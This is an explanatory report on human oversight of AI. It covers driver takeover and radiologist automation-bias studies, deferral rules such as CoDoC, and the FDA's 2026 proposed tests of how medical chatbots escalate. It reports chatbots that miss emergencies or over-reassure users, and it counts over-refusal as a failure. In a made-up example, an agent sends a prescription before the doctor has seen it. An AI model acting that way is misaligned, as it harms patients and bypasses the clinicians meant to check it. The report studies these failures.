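The Omnibus left the text of Articles 9, 13, 14, 15 and 26 unchanged, but it changed some related rules. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it. The people who oversee high-risk systems still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

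Another change should make it easier to design a handover. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to assess borrowers, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes. The company needs that information to choose a sensible trigger for the handover. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate chapter of the Act sets out the duties on general-purpose models.

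Many systems may be exempt from the oversight rules for years after these dates. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties don't apply to that type and model until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that started using a scoring model in November 2027 could keep using it without meeting Article 14 or Article 26 as long as its design didn't change significantly. Banks retrain such models regularly, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

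## Whether the person receiving the handover can use it

Article 14 of the AI Act gives people the power to step in, while vehicle and aircraft rules require systems to prompt them to take over. Both assume that the person is available, understands the situation and will do better than the machine. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly on drivers and radiologists, with mixed results.

### How quickly drivers respond

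On average, drivers take over well within the ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally guarantees them. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds from the request, or from the hazard itself, to first steer, brake or press a button.

Average takeover times for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Part of this spread arises because drivers choose to take longer when they have more time, and the slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. People were one second faster the second time they took over, so experiments that test the same person repeatedly probably underestimate how long a driver needs to respond to their first transition demand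 in months.

Across 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to regain control. This average measures only how quickly drivers took over, and it leaves out those who never responded. Only five of the studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish how much time is safe, but *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* misreports 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely.

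Most of this research concerns emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, instead studied unhurried handovers, such as before a planned motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The researchers argue that designers should plan for this whole range instead of the average. They also warn that a short lead time taken from emergency studies, such as seven seconds, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when nothing on the road requires it.

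Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a British simulator study of the ten-second window itself. The researchers analysed 87 drivers, who each completed eight short drives, most of them with something to do. After two to four minutes, the car asked them to take over when they felt ready and safe, and they had up to 30 seconds. These are the results from the larger of the two test sites, with 63 drivers:

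| Activity | Average time to take over | Drivers who fully stopped the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 3.1 s | 88% |
| Watching a film on a mounted phone | 4.3 s | 16% |
| Reading a magazine | 4.3 s | 90% |
| Doing a puzzle on paper | 4.4 s | 80% |
| Playing Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.6 s | 12% |

Individual times across both sites ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, the averages and standard deviations suggest that about 6% of drivers with a film or a game would take longer than ten seconds, compared with about 2% of drivers with nothing to do. The real shares could differ because the times for many activities formed two or three clusters.

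A slow response is not necessarily dangerous. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car starts to brake, but the driver can still take over until it stops. From 130 km/h, that allows about 19 seconds in all. The drawback is that the car brakes unnecessarily on a motorway. This fallback does not protect a driver who takes over after three seconds without knowing what is around the car, because taking over switches the automation off.

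### Taking the wheel before understanding the road

The last column of the table is more worrying than the times. Drivers watching a film responded about as quickly as those reading a magazine, but most of the film watchers started driving with the film still running, while most of the magazine readers put the magazine away. Drivers using a handheld phone took the longest on average at both sites, so the detailed results don't support the claim in the Department for Transport's summary that phone users took over more quickly. Eye-tracking also showed that drivers rarely checked their mirrors after the request.

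Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured the separate steps of a takeover. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator, some of whom read articles or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove at 120 km/h. These are the times by which 90% of the most distracted drivers had completed each step:

- looking at the road: 3 to 4 seconds
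- hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals: 6 to 7 seconds
- automation switched off: 7 to 8 seconds
- first glance at a mirror and at the speedometer: 12 to 15 seconds.

A driver who switched off the automation after 8 seconds and first looked in a mirror after 13 would travel about 170 metres in between. If that driver needed to change lanes to avoid roadworks, they might pull out without having seen a car beside them.

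It is harder to say how many crashes this would cause. UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, the German insurers' summary of the same study, reports that some drivers had collisions or critical situations after taking over, but these occurred to a similar extent in purely manual driving. That is reassuring, although a study of 60 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

The difference between responding quickly and driving well is clearer in drivers who have just woken, although a level 3 driver isn't supposed to sleep. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 24 people could nap for 20, 40 or 60 minutes in a simulator before the car woke them and gave them 30 seconds to take over. Drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep than when they had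 already been awake, but their takeover times were not significantly longer. The clearest delay came after the lightest stage. A regulator who measured only response times might conclude that drivers coped better after deep sleep than after light sleep.

A longer warning may help. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites work by Tan and Zhang in which drivers' awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that gave enough detail, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make their first deliberate input, and the recommended notice left them another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. If a driver needs those 6 seconds, a ten-second window leaves only 4 to put down the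 phone and take the wheel, less than the Tetris players took on average.

But Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse when the notice is longer than necessary, partly because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. Regulation No. 157 allows this because its ten seconds are a minimum, but a manufacturer would need to show that the prediction is accurate for the slowest drivers as well as typical ones.

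### Receivers who trust the machine too much

A radiologist usually has more time than a driver but can still use a handover poorly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

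Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, that it was surprising that even highly experienced readers were affected.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated, so these figures can't be applied directly to real hospitals. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often, which could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists who noticed several mistakes might have become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is nearly always right, but the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged them to trust the AI. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it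 doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done without any suggestions.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave more protection. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%, but with only 30 readings per group, the study could have missed an effect on them.

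Telling people to be careful may not stop them from following bad advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

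A system that defers to a human because its confidence is low usually still has a best guess. If the receiver sees that guess, they may follow it in the cases where it is least reliable. Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this with wildlife-camera images in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. People's accuracy improved when they could see that the system had deferred but could not see its prediction. The test would be worth repeating with clinicians, since the change is easy to make.

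### Losing the skill to take over

The person receiving the handover also has to stay good at the task. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

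If the doctors had come to rely on the AI, that would be a serious problem for any rule that depends on deferral, because people must handle the deferred cases without the system's help. But there is some reason to doubt that explanation. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was only 25.3%, below the unaided rate in the first. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but a before-and-after study can't rule out these explanations. A randomised trial could assign some doctors to regular sessions without AI and test everyone's unaided performance.

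Aviation has had the same concern for longer. The Air France 447 co-pilots had no training in manual flying at high altitude. A regulator can require some practice without knowing exactly how fast skills fade, but it needs evidence to decide how much practice to require.

### When deferral improves the result

Some handovers do improve the combined result. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023, *Nature Medicine*) developed CoDoC, a method that learns when to rely on diagnostic software and when to defer to a clinician. It needs only the software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case in a set. It finds the score ranges in which clinicians were right more often than the software, and defers future cases that fall in those ranges. The hospital doesn't have to retrain the software or give CoDoC the scans.

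The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from the UK, where two radiologists normally read every scan and a further review settles disagreements. It produced 25% fewer false positives than this procedure, with the same rate of missed cancers, and would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial systems tested.

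CoDoC improves on Chow's rule in its basic form by taking the clinician's mistakes into account. As before, p is the probability that the system is right and L is the cost of an error. If h is the probability that the person would get the same case right and t is the cost of the person's time, deferring costs t + (1 − h) × L on average. The system should therefore answer if

p > h − t/L.

With L = 20 and t = 1, the threshold is the familiar 95% if the receiver is always right (h = 1). If the receiver is right only 80% of the time on such cases (h = 0.8), the threshold falls to 75%. A rule that required deferral below 95% confidence would then pass many cases to someone more likely than the system to get them wrong. h has to be measured on the cases the system would defer, which are often the hardest, and with people working under realistic conditions.

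This is also the main weakness of the CoDoC study, which used opinions clinicians had given while reading ordinary lists of patients and assumed they would judge the deferred cases the same way. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting by AI gives radiologists a list with a higher share of cancers, which could subconsciously change how readily they call a scan suspicious.

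Later studies have tested related methods in live screening. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women whose radiologists could choose to use AI software. It labelled clearly normal scans as normal, warned radiologists if they cleared a highly suspicious one, and gave no opinion on the rest. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 5.7 when they didn't. Because they chose when to use it, part of the difference could have another cause.

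Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI software sent the riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 instead of 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. This is strong evidence that software can direct human attention well. But at least one radiologist still read every scan in both studies, so neither tested CoDoC's largest saving, which comes from letting the software decide some cases alone.

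### More handovers, less attention for each

Handing over more cases catches more of the system's mistakes but leaves staff less time to review each case. Suppose software handles 10,000 cases a week and would get 100 wrong on its own. Its monitor can run at a strict or a sensitive setting, and staff have 50 hours a week to review the cases it hands over.

| | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
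|---|---|---|
| Errors handed over (of 100) | 90 | 98 |
| Good cases handed over (of 9,900) | 495 (5%) | 1,485 (15%) |
| Share of handovers that were needed | 15% | 6% |
| Review time per case | 5.1 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Share of those errors that reviewers correct (assumed) | 90% | 70% |
| Errors corrected | 81 | 69 |

The sensitive setting hands over more errors, but staff correct 12 fewer. It would be worth using only if staff could correct at least 83% of the errors they receive. That seems unlikely with less than two minutes per case and 15 false alarms for every real error, since people who repeatedly find nothing wrong tend to look less carefully. The burden of a deferral therefore depends on how many others there are, as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars also showed.

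Very rare handovers are difficult for a different reason. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that long, uneventful periods of automated driving can make people sleepier and less ready to respond. Control room staff can do other work or practice cases during quiet periods, but drivers have fewer options.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that evidence like this undermines the usual case for human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. Requiring oversight anyway can legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can present a human check as the safeguard that makes the system acceptable. It can also shift the blame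 for failures from the agency and the vendor to the person who was supposed to catch them.

The second concern is realistic. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

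One reply is that better design can make oversight work. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its conclusions and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The first two are sensible, though the chest X-ray research suggests that information alone may have limited effect. Accountability may encourage independent thinking in a radiologist who has enough time, but holding one with two minutes per scan accountable comes close to the blame-shifting that Green describes.

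Training and workload limits are more promising for some tasks than others. Drivers in the takeover experiments took over faster after a single attempt, so a practice handover when someone first uses a level 3 car might help, if it also taught them to check their mirrors. Workload limits directly address the problem in the table above, but they cost money, and a company that automated a task to save on staff has a reason to resist them.

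Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight, and the public could review this before the system went into use. This goes further than most regulators would, but the demand for evidence seems right, and it applies to deferral as much as to continuous oversight. CoDoC and MASAI show that a human and a machine can do better together, but they don't show that other combinations will.

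The most useful test would compare the machine alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases, with a normal workload and without telling the person which cases are difficult. Much of the testing for cars would have to take place in a simulator, because nobody can safely let the automation continue past its limits on a public road. The regulator could recruit ordinary drivers, give them no warning of when the takeover demand will come, and count serious errors in the seconds before they take over and the minute after. The test would need many drivers, because even if 300 all took over without a serious error, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence.

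## Testing whether medical chatbots escalate correctly

When a medical chatbot tells someone to go to hospital, the patient has to carry out the handover. If it wrongly tells them to stay at home, there may be nobody else to notice the mistake. In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, the FDA suggested testing how medical devices built on generative AI make this decision, as well as testing their medical knowledge.

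No maker has to pass these tests yet. The FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency says it doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal power to use the approaches it discusses. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that responses to the paper are meant to inform future guidance, but that could take months or years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

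### Two axes of risk

The FDA is considering grading each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The consultancy page Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four positions on the first axis:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
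- directing an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care
- taking an action under a clinician's supervision
- taking an action autonomously.

Risk does not always rise with autonomy. Advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department ranks as high risk even though the software only provides information, while advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks as low risk. Among fully autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, because those drugs can cause fatal bleeding.

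The same output may also be riskier if it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. The risk can change during a conversation too. A chatbot might start by explaining what causes dizziness and end by telling the user to skip tonight's blood pressure tablet. The FDA would therefore assess realistic conversations from beginning to end.

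A maker can't move a device down the first axis by adding "talk to your doctor". If a chatbot tells a patient to take six more units of insulin tonight and to talk to their doctor, the patient still has a specific instruction and will probably follow it before the surgery opens. If the phrase appears under every answer, it also doesn't help the patient tell which answers are dangerous. Requiring a doctor to approve the dose before the patient sees it would be a real handover.

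The grid has large gaps. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say which functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would test general-purpose chatbots, which many people consult about their symptoms.

### Four tests of a handover

The FDA lists ten elements that a maker might test before sale, depending on the device's use and risk. Four directly concern handovers. The first two columns of this table follow Innolitics' summary, and the failures in the last column are made-up examples.

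| Element | What the FDA would test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| S.1: Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Under- and over-escalation, time to escalation, and resistance to over-reassurance | A patient describes worsening breathlessness, and the chatbot first mentions emergency care in its tenth reply |
| S.2: Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Staying within the intended use despite manipulation or a long conversation, without refusing too much | A chatbot for eczema gives advice on chest pain |
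| S.3: Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence, especially about contested or outdated information | A chatbot states a withdrawn dosing recommendation as settled fact |
| A.1: Agentic competencies | Safe planning, recognition of tool errors, and human checkpoints before irreversible actions | An agent sends a prescription to the pharmacy before the doctor has seen it |

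Time to escalation is a useful addition to S.1. A test that grades only the final answer would give full credit to the chatbot in the first example, although the patient might have lost 15 minutes or closed the app after the third reply.

S.2 corresponds to the operational design domain of a car, but the boundary is much harder to detect. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, explains in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* that an AI device may have capabilities beyond the scope its maker validated. A car can't keep to its lane without lane markings, but a language model sold for eczema can still produce a fluent answer about chest pain, so its maker has to add a boundary. The insulin software UpDoc has such a boundary and locks when its treatment plan doesn't cover a symptom. Counting over-refusal as a failure serves the same purpose as a minimum coverage requirement.

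S.1 and S.3 need separate tests because danger and uncertainty are different triggers. A chatbot can have high confidence that a drooping face and slurred speech need an ambulance, but low confidence about a harmless rash. The stroke symptoms call for escalation, while the rash needs only an ordinary deferral, perhaps to a pharmacist. If the maker used a single confidence threshold for both, the chatbot would send the patient with the rash to a clinician and might keep talking to the patient with the stroke.

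For agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, the difficult part of A.1 is deciding what the agent should do when no human responds. It can wait for a doctor to approve a routine prescription, but if the request concerns stroke treatment, waiting can cause permanent brain damage and proceeding without approval can cause a fatal bleed. A good test would leave some requests unanswered and check whether the agent calls someone else.

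The maker would have to test the finished product as patients will use it, including its instructions, safeguards and interface, not just the underlying language model. It would set the pass marks in advance. The people who judge the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Another language model could judge the answers if it met the same independence requirement.

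The FDA doesn't expect such tests to be sufficient by themselves. It is considering a second stage, called clinical confirmation, with five possible methods:

1. running the device on past patients' real inputs
2. "shadow deployment", where the device runs during live care but nobody sees its output
3. consultations with actors trained to play patients
4. clinicians' judgements of how the device handled real cases
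5. a prospective clinical study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Shadow deployment is safe for patients, but it can't show whether they would follow the chatbot's advice. Actors playing patients can respond to the advice, but they don't face a real patient's decisions, such as whether to wake the children at 3 a.m. and drive to hospital.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

A medical chatbot that fails to escalate an urgent case delays treatment. Unnecessary escalation wastes patients' time and money, exposes them to tests they don't need and makes seriously ill people wait longer. It can also lead users to ignore the chatbot's warnings. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

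Suppose a test has 1,000 conversations, 100 of them emergencies, and each chatbot either sends the patient to hospital or doesn't. As in the earlier examples of Chow's rule, a missed emergency has a loss of 20 and an unnecessary handover a loss of 1.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed (of 100) | 45 | 5 |
| Other patients sent to hospital (of 900) | 5 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
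| Under-escalation rate | 45% | 5% |
| Over-escalation rate | 0.6% | 5% |
| Total loss | 905 | 145 |

Each chatbot makes 50 mistakes, but A's do more than six times as much harm. A chatbot that sent nobody to hospital would have 90% accuracy and a loss of 2,000. One that sent everybody would have 10% accuracy and a loss of 900, slightly less than A's loss.

The results also depend on the share of emergencies in the test, which is probably much higher than in real use because the test is designed to include plenty of them. If only 100 of 10,000 real conversations were emergencies and the error rates stayed the same, A would miss 45 emergencies and send 55 other patients to hospital, while B would miss 5 and send 495. A's accuracy would then be 99% and B's 95%. B would still do less harm, with a loss of 595 against A's 955, because the example treats a missed emergency as 20 times as bad as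 an unnecessary visit. If a missed emergency were less than 11 times as bad, A would do less harm.

People will disagree about that ratio. A regulator could avoid some of the argument by capping the two error rates separately, for example at 10% of emergencies missed and 10% of other patients sent to hospital. B would pass, while A and the chatbot that escalates everyone would fail. But B's pass would be uncertain, because it missed 5 of 100 emergencies, and its true miss rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. The test would need several hundred emergencies to establish whether B's true rate is below the cap.

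Real triage also has more than two levels. Telling a patient having a heart attack to see a doctor tomorrow is a worse error than telling them to take a taxi to hospital instead of calling an ambulance, so a score should reflect how far the advice was from the right level.

### What experiments have found

A randomised study suggests that testing a chatbot without users can be very misleading. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what level of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

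When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. Users often left out important details, and the models sometimes gave misleading or inconsistent advice. Of two people who described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

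The participants were only pretending to be ill, and a frightened patient might describe their symptoms more or less carefully. All three models are also out of date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Newer models may be better at asking follow-up questions that draw out a missing symptom, a skill the FDA would test separately. But the gap between the model alone and the model with a user was so large that a maker should have to measure it. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA has recognised that it may sometimes be right to test the human and the AI together.

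*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases covering 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. The product recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies and too much in roughly two-thirds of the non-urgent cases. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

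Both errors move the recommendation towards the middle of the scale. A chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor soon would make both, and might still look cautious to someone who read only a few of its answers. In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation changed were about 12 times as high when a relative or friend had played down the symptoms. Most of those changes were towards less urgent care, which is the over-reassurance that S.1 is meant to catch.

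The test format may have caused some of the failures. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera partially replicated the original test in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026). They objected that the original made the product choose from four lettered options and prevented it from asking questions. They tested five general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios. The models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when messages were written as a patient might write them. In a direct comparison of answer formats, three models got no more than 24% right when they had to pick a letter but 100% when they could answer in their own words.

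The replication didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it can't show how that product would have done with free-text answers. It does show that a regulator could fail a safe chatbot, or pass a dangerous one, because of how the test collects answers. Free text is closer to real use, but someone then has to decide whether "you should really get this looked at today" counts as sending a patient to hospital. Since these two studies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models whose error rates may be quite different.

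Wording unrelated to medicine can also change the advice. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages by adding typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain language or dramatic phrasing, and gave them to four models, including GPT-4. The changes made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to suggest managing the problem at home. The models are old, but the method needs few resources and would suit the FDA's proposed robustness tests, which include rephrased inputs and repeated runs.

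Repeated runs matter because a model can give different answers to the same question. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors wrote scoring criteria for 5,000 health conversations, some about emergency referrals. The best model at the time, o3, scored 60% on average, but its score fell by about a third when the researchers counted only the worst of 16 answers to each question. For emergencies, regulators should arguably set requirements for the worst answer, since each patient gets only one answer. An OpenAI model graded the answers, so the results for OpenAI's own models wouldn't meet the FDA's proposed standard of independence.

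Deferring every case to a doctor can avoid much of the problem. Vedadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. It sends a summary and a proposed plan to a doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. In 60 simulated consultations, it took better histories and wrote better summaries than clinicians working under the same restriction, although the researchers cautioned that the clinicians weren't used to working that way. This design requires a doctor to be available for every patient. It still needs a version of S.1, because a patient with a heart attack can't wait in the doctor's queue.

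### Finding missed emergencies after launch

Studies of a particular model can go out of date within months, and a device maker may not control when the model underneath its product changes. The FDA is considering regular retests, independent clinicians' reviews of real conversations, and monitoring for declining performance. It asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if there is more monitoring afterwards.

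Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model and that monitoring finds failures nobody predicted. The firm sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, but its argument is reasonable, especially for changes to the underlying model.

It is weaker for missed emergencies, which are hard to find in a chatbot's records. If the chatbot sends a healthy person to hospital, a doctor will probably discover the mistake, but if it tells someone with a heart attack to rest, the conversation ends without a doctor checking the advice. Reviewing random samples doesn't help much. A sample of 1,000 conversations with an emergency rate of 1% would contain about ten emergencies, and a chatbot with B's error rate would have a 60% chance of handling all ten correctly. Reviewers could instead concentrate on conversations that mention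 dangerous symptoms, and makers could ask users a day later whether they had needed urgent care. Until a maker can show that its monitoring finds missed emergencies, it seems unwise to relax the pre-sale tests of S.1.

### Licensing a chatbot like a doctor

The FDA modelled its approach loosely on how doctors qualify. The agency calls this "competency assessment" in a press release, and Innolitics lists several academic proposals that it cites. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes one by Patel and Blumenthal, in which clinical AI tools would train with expert clinicians in something like a residency, then undergo retraining and certification over time. The FDA or a new national board with public and private members could certify the tools, and the scheme would need funding.

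Bressman proposes a similar "road to licensure" as an alternative to the FDA's current approval routes, with rigorous training before release and supervision during use. Awesome Capital's 2026 blog post *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* quotes Bressman as saying that the tools are already widely used but largely avoid regulatory oversight.

A licence based on general medical knowledge would be weak evidence that a chatbot escalates correctly, unless the exam tested escalation separately and in detail. Licensing is attractive because nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask, just as nobody tests a doctor on every disease. Exams work for doctors partly because a person who can diagnose 50 conditions can usually be trusted to use common sense about the 51st. That inference is less secure for a language model, which may name the right condition and still recommend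 the wrong level of care. A blind spot in a popular chatbot also affects everyone who uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

### Comments from business, clinicians and patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. One of the most detailed is a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, whose members include device makers and AI model developers (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026)). The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, with worked examples, because manufacturers and reviewers might otherwise classify similar products differently. It agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, and that the criteria should count harm from both over- and under-escalation.

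The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage makers to design around them. This is a particular danger for escalation, because a maker that wanted its chatbot to count as "non-directive" might replace "call an ambulance now" with "some people with these symptoms seek medical care". The product would then appear less risky but would no longer give patients a clear instruction in an emergency.

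The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as recognising when escalation is warranted, and report where a system is unreliable. This approach seems right for escalation, although a fixed public test would soon leak into the training data of new models. Secret test sets would help prevent this, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA has asked whether independent organisations could hold them.

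The Chamber is less convincing when it argues that the FDA shouldn't presume a function is riskier because a patient uses it. For decisions about urgent care, that presumption looks justified until a maker shows that patients can use its product safely, because participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment did no better with a chatbot than without one. Other functions can carry less risk. A list of questions for next month's appointment, for example, is safer than an instruction to change a dose.

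Provider groups told the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The provider groups have a financial interest in that position, but a doctor who receives a patient after a chatbot's mistake usually had no chance to prevent it. The case for holding developers responsible is less clear if a hospital chose the chatbot and ignored its warnings.

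The American Medical Association has asked Congress to require systems that detect suicidal users and hand them over to appropriate help, according to Medical Economics. It also wants the FDA to review any chatbot that diagnoses or treats mental illness, regardless of any disclaimer. Patients also commented on the discussion paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). In an earlier submission to the FDA, the National Health Council, a patient organisation, asked for labels that state when human oversight is recommended. Such labels help people choose a product, but a patient in an emergency is unlikely to read one.

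Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the US, states license doctors, and the FDA regulates the products doctors use. A test of whether a device escalates correctly fits fairly easily within the FDA's usual work because it measures a product's safety in its intended use, but a licence to practise would be much harder to fit.

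## What is required and measured in general-purpose models

People take their symptoms to general-purpose chatbots as well as to medical devices, and they use the same models to draft contracts, manage email and change live software. A model can stop short of doing what a user asks for three quite different reasons:

| Why the model stops | Example | What would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know | A user asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist | Information, such as a reliable web page |
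| Its developer's policy forbids the task | A user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen | Usually nothing the user can supply |
| It needs permission | An agent is about to delete 4,000 customer records | A "yes" from someone with the authority to give it |

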